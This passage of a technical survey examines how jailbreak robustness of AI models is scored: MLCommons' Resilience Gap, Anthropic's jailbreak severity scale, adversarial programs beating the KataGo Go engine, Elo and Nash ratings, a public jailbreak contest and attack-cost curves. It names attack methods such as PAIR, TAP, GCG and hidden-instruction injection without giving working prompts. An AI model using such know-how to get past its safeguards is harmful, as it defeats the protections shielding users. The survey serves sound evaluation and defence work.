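MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives results for 39 text models. Their safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them got a lower grade. For five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.27 points. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists three text models with a safety grade of Very Good and none with Excellent. MLCommons removed the models' names, so nobody can use these results to choose between products.

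A small gap doesn't mean a model is safe. A model that gives a harmful answer to every request, with or without an attack, has a gap of zero. In a less extreme case, system C falls from 99% safe to 80% under attack, and system D falls from 70% to 60%. C has the larger gap but gives half as many harmful answers under attack as D.

Replacing the subtraction with a ratio wouldn't solve this. C keeps 81% of its safe answers under attack and D keeps 86%. C's harmful answers become 20 times as common, while D's increase by only a third. D looks better by all of these measures because they describe how much a system changes, and C started with more safe answers. Only the scores under attack show which system is safer when attacked.

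Goel and colleagues call the gap the benchmark's "ultimate score", but they report all three values and grade safety under attack separately. A grade depends on the share of harmful answers compared with that of a reference model:

- Excellent: at most 0.1% of answers are harmful.
- Very Good: at most half the reference model's share.
- Good: between 0.5 and 1.5 times its share.
- Fair: from 1.5 to just under 3 times its share.
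- Poor: at least 3 times its share.

Both grades use the same reference values. If the reference model gives harmful answers to 8% of requests, the two systems come out as follows:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without attack | 99% | 70% |
| Safe under attack | 80% | 60% |
| Resilience Gap | 19 points | 10 points |
| Grade without attack | Very Good | Poor |
| Grade under attack | Fair | Poor |

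The grades show that C is safer in both conditions, which the gap does not. But D's grade stays the same although its harmful answers rose from 30% to 40%, because the lowest grade has no lower limit.

Goel and colleagues keep the two grades separate because a system can refuse plain requests well but resist attacks poorly, or the reverse. Comparing the grades helps developers decide what to fix. C's developer should work on recognising disguised requests, while D's developer must first improve D's refusals of plain requests.

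The gap is more questionable as a condition for release. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies use the grades to set safety goals and also set a maximum gap for each type of harm. With a limit of 15 points, C would fail and D would pass, unless D's poor grade ruled it out. C's developer could meet the limit by making the model less safe when it is not under attack. A minimum score under attack would not create this incentive.

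### Judge errors in the gap

MLCommons uses the same judge in both conditions so that the difference reflects only the attacks. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both. Goel and colleagues tested their judge on 921 items to which they had applied the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. They considered this too inaccurate for version 1.0, but stable enough to grade systems.

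If these error rates apply with and without attacks, the earlier formula for judge errors becomes

measured share of harmful answers = 0.297 + 0.532 × true share

The 0.297 cancels in the subtraction, so the measured gap is about 53% of the true one. The average fall of 19.81 points would then correspond to a true fall of about 37 points.

However, the judge may make fewer mistakes on answers to plain requests, since these are often easier to read. If it never wrongly flagged a safe answer to a plain request, a perfectly safe system would have a measured gap of 29.7 points, all of it due to the judge's errors. The average gap could therefore be too small or too large.

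### A fixed set of attacks

The attacks in the benchmark are public and widely known, and the testers apply each one once to each request, so the test is repeatable and the same for every system. Like RobustBench, the benchmark fixes the attacker's effort but doesn't measure how much more effort would be needed to break the systems that resist.

An average over attacks also measures how safe a system is against an attacker who picks one attack at random. Suppose a tester uses ten attacks, and each succeeds on a different tenth of the requests. The system is 90% safe on average, but someone who tries all ten attacks will succeed on every request. If all ten succeed on the same tenth of the requests, the average is still 90%, but someone who tries them all will succeed on only that tenth. Goel and colleagues record the result of every attack on every request, so they could also calculate the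 success rate of an attacker who tries every attack.

They acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any harmful answer under attack could carry nearly the same risk. They therefore say the benchmark is not a risk assessment. They want it to encourage developers to fix known weaknesses.

A model's known weaknesses may be a poor guide to its other weaknesses. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported how 15 models responded to attacks in a single message and to attacks spread over a conversation. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single messages and 24.68% with conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but for Amazon's Nova Lite it was 34.74 percentage points lower with conversations. Cisco criticises AILuminate for using only single messages. The original safety test does use only single messages,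 but the attack generator in the jailbreak benchmark also includes conversations.

Developers can also train models for the test because its 1,200 requests come from a public practice set. A model trained on them may do better than it would on new requests. MLCommons normally keeps a second set secret to prevent this. MLCommons (2026) listed broader coverage of attack types and reproducible attack code among its next priorities when it described version 0.7 in February 2026. Reproducible code would let outsiders check results, but it would also make the attacks easier to train against.

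### Grading a jailbreak instead of a model

The Frontier Model Forum's scale rates jailbreaks rather than models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a system based on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

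Supporters of a shared scale want developers and outsiders to agree on which reports are urgent. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the problems are and set their own deadlines for fixing them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never disappear entirely, so organisations need a standard way to decide which to deal with first.

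Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published its own draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it shows in more detail how such a rating can work. It has four components:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known jailbreak into a working attack.
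- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find. Otherwise, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another.

Suppose each of the four components runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack but is secret and very hard to use, so it scores 4, 4, 0 and 0. Another scores 2 on everything. Both total 8, but if the assessor multiplied the scores instead, the first would get 0 and the second 16. Multiplying would be a mistake here because a secret jailbreak may leak, so it is not always safer to stop high scores from making up for low ones.

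Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If one point on any component also multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, adding points amounts to multiplying risk factors, as with logarithms, and a score of 0 means a low factor rather than no risk. This would justify adding the scores, but it assumes that a point of breadth matters as much as a point of discoverability, and the draft includes no measurements to support that.

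The assessor may raise the level above the calculated one but may not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that exposes one critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable. The rule helps account for dangers that the formula misses, but it also means two assessors can give the same jailbreak different levels.

This scale scores effort explicitly, but less effort means a higher score, the reverse of a cost of attack. Anthropic scores the work of finding a jailbreak separately from the work of using it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. Discoverability therefore covers the work of inventing a jailbreak, which the computation figures for ready-made templates left out. But a few broad grades can't distinguish small differences in effort, and once the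 assessor adds them to the other scores, the level alone doesn't show whether a jailbreak is severe because it is powerful or because it is easy to find or use.

The level can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. Publishing a jailbreak raises its score, because it gets 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the full score as soon as someone posts it online.

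## Go programs: ratings from games between attacker and defender

One set of results from a two-player game can rate both attackers and defenders, whereas Anthropic's scale rates jailbreaks and the MLCommons grades rate models. The best-known experiments used Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

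KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

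In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, so this was a grey-box attack.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing whenever a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

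They trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%. The adversary also beats KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
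| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, since each comes from only 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

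Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They track the computation because someone could also beat KataGo by training a Go program long enough to make it stronger, which they would not call an attack.

### Defended programs and new adversaries

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. A network trained this way, using just 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the ring adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

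Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks that had practised with ring positions for longer. They also tried two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the old architecture was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

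| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
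| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring trick. The exception, in the first row, makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Since the transformer was also vulnerable to the ring trick, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may not explore enough unusual positions.

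The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. A win rate therefore means little unless we know how much search each side used.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced the original ring adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That adversary is a static attack, however, and the study leaves other adversarial strategies to future research. Results for the other defences suggest that a newly trained adversary would do better.

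### What the attack cost

Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the defender. As with other attacks, the amount measured in an experiment is only an upper bound on this minimum.

The computation used in an attack is often expressed as a share of the defender's training computation, which can be misleading. The original ring adversary took 2,223 GPU days, or 10% of KataGo's training by a newer estimate. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days, or 9%. The second attack used 65% more computation, but its share was lower because KataGo had trained for nearly twice as long. The transformer's adversary used 467% of the transformer's training computation. This looks like strong protection, but the transformer had trained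 for only 563 GPU days, and most of its adversary's computation had gone into the original ring adversary.

The shares also include the compute used to train earlier adversaries. Of the 3,671 GPU-days, 3,378 had gone into an adversary that already existed, so adapting it to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of that network's training compute. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the attack costs about $88,000 for someone starting from scratch and $7,000 for someone who can copy the earlier adversary, much as a published jailbreak makes an attack cheaper for anyone who copies it.

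In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A developer who wants to block attacks before anyone uses them has to do both. The nine rounds took about 6,600 GPU days, and the adversary that then won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU days.

### Elo ratings and cycles

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise each player's results in one number. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that A beats B is

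1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means a predicted 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game, the rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. Over many games, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

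Elo ratings work poorly when the players form a cycle, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains. Suppose the ring adversary always beats KataGo, KataGo always beats a certain amateur, and the amateur always beats the adversary. Each player wins one of its two pairings, which is the same total that equal ratings predict, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game, although every result is certain.

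Adding copies of one player makes the predictions worse. Suppose more amateurs of exactly the same strength join, and every pair plays equally often. Solving for the ratings gives:

| | One amateur | Two amateurs | Ten amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's rating | 0 | +92 | +384 |
| Each amateur's rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary's rating | 0 | −92 | −384 |
| Predicted chance that KataGo beats the adversary | 50% | 74% | 99% |

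KataGo's rating rises because it beats every amateur, and the adversary's falls because it loses to all of them. With ten amateurs, Elo predicts that KataGo will almost always beat the adversary, even though KataGo loses every game between them.

Milder cycles occur in ordinary play. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, and a rival program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested an extended rating that gives each player a few extra numbers to describe cycles, and it predicted all three favourites correctly.

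Elo can still be a reasonable choice when results are scarce. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo often predicted real games better than more complex models, even when its assumptions were wrong, though the complex models did better when each player had played many games. But good average accuracy on ordinary games is of little use to a defender, because an attacker looks for the one opponent whose results don't fit the ratings.

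### Exploitability

Exploitability describes a player by its worst opponent instead of its average one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability = the most any opponent can win on average − what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly

In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play earns 0 on average. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper, so the exploitability is 1 point per game. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is still paper, which wins 50% of games and loses 25%, so the exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

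In small games, a computer can find the best opponent exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so with linear programming, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for this method. The paper also warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit those opponents' mistakes but have serious weaknesses themselves.

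Experimenters can only train an opponent and measure how often it wins. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate going first, perfect play also earns 0 in Go. The ring adversary's 97.3% win rate then gives a lower bound of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 on KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, just as a measured attack success rate gives only a lower bound.

A low measured value may therefore only mean that the opponent trained badly. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate KataGo networks did well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that these networks were probably no more robust than the last network.

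Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the opponent. A perfect Go player would probably beat both KataGo and an amateur nearly every time, so both may be close to maximum exploitability. To compare them, a tester would have to measure how much computation it takes to train a program that beats each.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to stop copies from changing the ratings. It starts from the log-odds of each pairing, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. The log-odds are 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning.

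The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a mix of players that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several, Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A player's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

Suppose each player in the cycle wins its favourable pairing 99% of the time. The equilibrium gives each a weight of one-third, and KataGo's rating is

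⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 4.6 + ⅓ × (−4.6) = 0

The other two players also get a rating of 0. If a second identical amateur joins, the two amateurs each get one-sixth of the weight, and every rating stays at 0. With ten amateurs, each gets one-thirtieth. If one player has better than even odds against each of the others, it gets all the weight, so weak players can't inflate anyone's rating.

Nash averaging still gives only one number per player. These numbers correctly show that none of the three is best overall, but they don't show that KataGo will lose to the adversary.

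The ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the results. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and C beats A in 51%. All three get a rating of 0. If A instead wins 51% of its games against C, A has better than even odds against both others and gets all the weight. B's rating then falls from 0 to −1.5, far below the other two, although none of B's results changed. Testers would need thousands of games to tell 49% from 51% reliably.

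The same method can rate programs and tasks together. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to results from 54 Atari video games, and a human player tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that too many of the games suited the programs. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium ratings may depend on only a few tasks and leave most of the data unused. A tester also can't give an important task more weight by including it several times.

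Nash averaging can't account for opponents that weren't included. Before anyone trained the ring adversary, KataGo would have beaten every other entrant and received all the weight. AttackBench's area scores similarly depend on which attacks are in the pool.

### Who takes part, and how hard they try

Attackers and defenders of chatbots don't play a symmetrical game, but testers can still record how each attack does against each defence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, using a method called AdvGame. It reports these attack success rates:

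| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, another training method | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender is much more robust than Self-RedTeam's against three of the attackers, but slightly less robust against GCG. The 11.3% comes from the attacker that trained alongside this defender, and someone could train a new attacker against the finished model. In Go, the nine-round program had also beaten all its earlier opponents.

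Results for newer models also depend on the attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, campaigns of 50,000 static attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. TAP succeeded on 5.02% of requests against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1, less than a twofold difference, but the rates with PAP were 0.42% and 7.63%, an 18-fold difference. Much of the gap under TAP arose because Fable 5.1 answers more prompts overall, but the gap under PAP remained when the testers counted only answered prompts.

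If a test includes many variants of one attack, defenders that are weak against it will look worse. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rates prompts and models jointly by a game equilibrium to avoid this. As near-copies of prompts that counted against one Gemini model were added, up to 1,000 of them, Elo ratings became increasingly skewed, while the equilibrium ratings changed much less. This stability is useful if the copies are an accident of how testers collected the prompts. If most real attackers use that attack, though, the copies carry information worth keeping.

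A joint rating should also show how much effort each side made. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models in ten games, lists the cost per turn next to each Elo rating. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1,648 at 16 cents per turn, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,459 at 4 cents. By the Elo formula, Carbon should win 75% of their games, at nearly four times the cost. GPT-6 Astra costs 31 cents per turn and is rated slightly below Flash, so it is not on the Pareto frontier of rating and cost. The margin of error given for each rating covers only chance in the games, not the choice of models.

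Each model should have separate ratings as attacker and defender, because a model that writes strong jailbreaks may itself be easy to jailbreak. *The Token Games* (2026) has models set puzzles for one another and solve them, and gives each model a single Elo rating for both. It notes that a model good at solving puzzles need not be good at setting them.

### Who moves last

KataGo won all 50 games against the ring adversary, but it lost nearly half its games after the adversary was trained again. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked adaptively failed in the same way.

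*AutoDojo* (2026) builds this order of moves into a benchmark of how well AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. After a developer chooses a defence, the benchmark rewrites the instructions until they get past it or the search ends. If the developer trains a detector on those rewritten instructions, the benchmark searches again against the new detector. The most robust defences restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

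Two defences then face different attacks, but the comparison can still be fair if both attackers start with the same knowledge and budget. AutoDojo reports single runs without margins of error, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

### A public contest

The attacks in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker come from public contests with cash prizes. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models whose names they didn't know. They broke the models' safeguards in 157,308 attempts (2.8%). The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

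Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A model's rate therefore depends heavily on who attacked it. Suppose experts break model M in 10% of attempts and novices in 1%, while model N is twice as hard for both groups, at 5% and 0.5%. If novices make 90% of the attempts on M and experts make 90% of those on N, the measured rates are 1.9% for M and 4.55% for N, so N looks weaker even though it is harder for both groups to break.

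Hiding the models' names makes it harder for experts to pick a target by reputation, but they may still spend more time on models that resist them. If participants try several models each, testers can correct for this by estimating each person's skill and each model's resistance together, as Elo does for two players. The correction would still fail where one person's favourite trick works on model M and another's works on model N, because it gives each person a single skill rating for all models.

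In a contest, the attackers move last because they can change their attacks in response to the model. Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests in benchmarks for new models. It keeps the benchmark items private, but a developer may already have fixed the weaknesses that earlier contests revealed. A new model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still break easily when people attack it directly.

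## How the scores rank the same results differently

The scores discussed so far differ in what they rate, how they count effort and how they treat a system that no attack has broken:

| Score | What it rates | Unit of effort | How success and effort combine | If no attack succeeds | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Image classifiers | None (fixed attack) | Robust accuracy at one perturbation size | The image counts as robust | Strength of the known attacks |
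| AttackBench | Attacks on image classifiers | Passes through the classifier, up to 2,000 | Area under the robust accuracy curve | The image adds the largest possible area | Other attacks in the pool |
| Adversarial hypervolume | Image classifiers | None (fixed attack) | Average margin over a range of perturbation sizes | The remaining margin counts | The classifier's confidence, the end of the range |
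| Risk-compute curves | Language models | FLOPs | Computation for 50% success | Infinite cost | Size of the judge |
| Fair-ASR | Attacks on chatbots | Target calls | Average calls up to the first success | The full budget counts as the cost | The budget, the helper model |
| FAR.AI's dollar costs | Chatbot safeguards | Dollars | Spending per universal jailbreak | "More than" a lower bound | Prices, the toolkit, length of the search |
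| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Language models | None | Weighted mean of refusals and helpful answers | Full marks for refusing | Weights, choice of harms |
| MLCommons' Resilience Gap | Language models | None (fixed attacks) | Fall in safe answers under attack | A gap of zero | Safety without attack, judge errors |
| Anthropic's severity scale | Single jailbreaks | Grades for ease of use and discovery | Sum of four grades | Does not arise | Whether the jailbreak is public |
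| Training-compute robustness | Go programs | Training computation | Least computation for a chosen win rate | No upper bound on the cost | Earlier adversaries that an attacker can copy |

Four of these ten scores fix the attacker's effort or leave it out. The other six measure it in different units, so nobody can convert results from one score to another. Even when the unit and the results are the same, the way a score combines success and effort can determine which system looks safer.

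Suppose testers attack two hypothetical chatbots, X and Y, with the same harmful requests. With a budget of $1 per request, attacks succeed on 40% of requests to X and 5% of requests to Y. The rates are 45% and 30% with $10, and 50% and 80% with $100. X is easier to break on a small budget, but a larger budget helps the attacker much more against Y, which is the easier one to break at $100.

| Score | X | Y | Which looks safer |
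|---|---|---|---|
| Success at $1 | 40% | 5% | Y |
| Success at $10 | 45% | 30% | Y |
| Success at $100 | 50% | 80% | X |
| Smallest tested budget that reaches 50% | $100 | $100 | Neither |
| Cost of 50% success, with straight lines between the budgets | $100 | $46 | X |
| Highest success per dollar | 0.40 | 0.05 | Y |
| Average success from $1 to $100, linear axis | 0.47 | 0.52 | X |
| Average success from $1 to $100, logarithmic axis | 0.45 | 0.36 | Y |

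Ehghaghi and colleagues define the cost of 50% success as the smallest tested budget that reaches it, so X and Y tie. If we instead assume that success rises in a straight line between budgets, success against Y goes from 30% at $10 to 80% at $100 and reaches 50% at $46. Lowering the threshold to 40% makes Y look safer, because reaching it costs $1 for X and $28 for Y.

Success per dollar is the success rate divided by the budget. At any single budget, it ranks the models in the same order as the success rate does, because every model's rate is divided by the same number. If each model's score is its highest success per dollar across all budgets, only the $1 results affect the ranking.

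### The choice of axis

The two averages at the bottom of the table come from the same points joined by straight lines. Between $1 and $10, average success is 42.5% for X and 17.5% for Y. Between $10 and $100, it is 47.5% for X and 55% for Y. On a linear axis, the upper interval covers $90 out of $99, or 91% of the range:

X: (9 × 42.5% + 90 × 47.5%) ÷ 99 = 47%

Y: (9 × 17.5% + 90 × 55%) ÷ 99 = 52%

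On a logarithmic axis, the two intervals count equally because each spans a tenfold increase, and the averages become 45% for X and 36% for Y.

The average success rate over a range of budgets is the chance that an attacker with a randomly drawn budget succeeds. Averaging on a linear axis implies that ten times as many attackers have between $10 and $100 to spend as have between $1 and $10. Averaging on a logarithmic axis implies that the two groups are equally large. Because the choice of axis determines the mix of attackers, a tester who publishes an average should explain why that mix is realistic.

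The straight lines between tested budgets are also an assumption. A more cautious tester might hold each success rate constant until the next tested budget. The averages on the linear axis are then 45% for X and 28% for Y, so Y looks safer on both axes. X's lead on the linear axis therefore depends on the success rates between $10 and $100, where the testers have no data, so a test at $30 would help more than debating the formula.

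### When one curve is lower at every budget

Suppose a third chatbot, Z, has attack success rates of 3%, 20% and 45%, which are lower than X's at all three budgets. An average multiplies the success rate at each budget by a weight and adds up the results, so Z's average is lower than X's whatever the weights are, provided that none is negative. Stretching or compressing the axis only changes the weights, so it can't reverse the ranking either. Reaching any given success rate also takes at least as large a budget for Z as for X.

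When two curves cross, the safety ranking depends on a decision about which budgets matter. If all the weight is on $1, Y looks safer than X, but if all the weight is on $100, X looks safer than Y. He et al. found such a crossing between two real attacks, with TAP ahead after five calls and Best-of-N ahead after 100.

Three budgets are enough to show that Z is at least as safe as X everywhere between $1 and $100. An attacker can leave money unspent, so the true success rate never falls as the budget grows. From $1 to $10, attacks succeed at most 20% of the time on Z and at least 40% on X. From $10 to $100, they succeed at most 45% of the time on Z and at least 45% on X.

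The same argument doesn't work for Z and Y, even though Z did better than Y at every tested budget. Success against Z might jump to 45% at $15, while success against Y stays at 30% until just below $100. The curves would then cross twice between two tested budgets.

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' HarmBench tests of Qwen3-4B, safety training lowered the whole curve for template attacks but raised it for GCG. To compare the model with and without safety training overall, one has to decide how to combine the attacks.

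### Four tests for a combined score

A combined score should pass the following tests:

- **Lower curve:** A system with a lower success rate at every budget must not look less safe.
- **Extra attack:** Adding an attack must never make a system look safer.
- **Units:** Changing dollars to cents must not change the ranking.
- **No invented costs:** A system that nobody has broken must not get a made-up price.

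The main types of score do as follows:

| Type of score | Lower curve | Extra attack | Units | No invented costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the best attack at one budget | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cost of 50% success with the best attack | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the tester writes "more than" |
| Average over budgets of the best attack's success | Passes | Passes | Depends on the axis | Passes within the tested range |
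| Average success over all attacks | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Area compared with that of the best system tested | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes within the tested range |
| Points for resistance plus points for cost | Passes | Passes with the best attack | Fails | Fails |
| Developer's cost divided by attacker's cost | Fails | Passes with the fastest attack | Passes | Fails |

If one attack succeeds on 45% of requests to X and the tester adds another that succeeds on 5%, the average success rate falls to 25%. X then looks safer, even though every attacker can still use the first attack.

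The results for Qwen3-4B show the same problem. These are the success rates on HarmBench after ten steps:

| | Original model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| Average of PAIR and templates | 92% | 79% |
| Average of all three | 73% | 75% |
| Best attack | 98% | 83% |

Adding GCG lowers the average attack success rate on the original model from 92% to 73%, which makes that model look slightly safer than the safety-trained one. The best attack's success rate stays the same, because adding an attack can't lower the maximum. This also holds if the tester picks the best attack separately at each budget.

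FAR.AI's average cost per universal jailbreak also fails this test. If the researchers had added 1,000 useless candidates to the random search, they would have made another 40,000 first-stage attempts on Grok 4.5. That could have nearly doubled the $58 average without making Grok any harder to break.

A score that compares each system with the best one can rise even when the system has not become more robust. Suppose one classifier's robust accuracy curve has an area of 6 and the best classifier's has an area of 10, so the first scores 60%. If a new attack lowers the best classifier's area to 8 and has no effect on the first, the first classifier's score rises to 75%.

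Scoring a system by the most successful attack tends to overstate that attack's success rate, because luck and judge errors help determine which attack comes first. A system that has faced 50 attacks will therefore look weaker than an equally safe one that has faced five. Testers should use the same attacks on both systems, then rerun the most successful one on new requests.

When a score adds two quantities with different units, the choice of unit can change the ranking. Suppose a score adds the percentage of requests that a model resists at $10 to its cost of 50% success in dollars. X gets 55 + 100 = 155 and Y gets 70 + 46 = 116, so X looks safer. If the cost is in hundreds of dollars instead, X gets 55 + 1 = 56 and Y gets 70 + 0.46 = 70.46, so Y looks safer. Multiplying the two numbers avoids the problem, because changing the unit then multiplies every score by the same factor.

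An average over budgets can fail this test too. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a tester who wants a logarithmic axis to start at zero may plot log(1 + cost). The averages from $1 to $100 are then 0.45 for X and 0.36 for Y with costs in cents, but 0.47 and 0.51 with costs in thousands of dollars. The axis is nearly logarithmic when the numbers are large, because adding 1 hardly changes them, and nearly linear when they are small, because log(1 + cost) is then almost proportional to the cost.

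The test covers only changes that multiply every cost by the same factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings by FLOPs carry over to energy, time and dollars because a fixed factor connects them. That holds if every attack runs on the same hardware at the same price, but not if one attack runs on the attacker's own computer and another uses a provider that charges per token. In that case, a change in ranking may reflect a real difference in what the attackers pay.

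Attacks on X never reached 60% success, so reaching it would cost more than $100, the largest budget tested. For Y, linear interpolation between the tested budgets puts the cost at $64. These results are enough to show that X is more expensive to break by this measure. But a formula that adds or averages costs needs an exact figure for X, which the tester would have to invent. Entering $100 would understate the cost, and entering infinity would mean that no budget is enough.

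A tester might instead fit a curve and extend it. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which applies survival analysis to language models under attack, gives formulas for several suitable curves. Two of them describe the share of requests that still resist after spending t:

Weibull: S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Log-logistic: S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/λ)^k)

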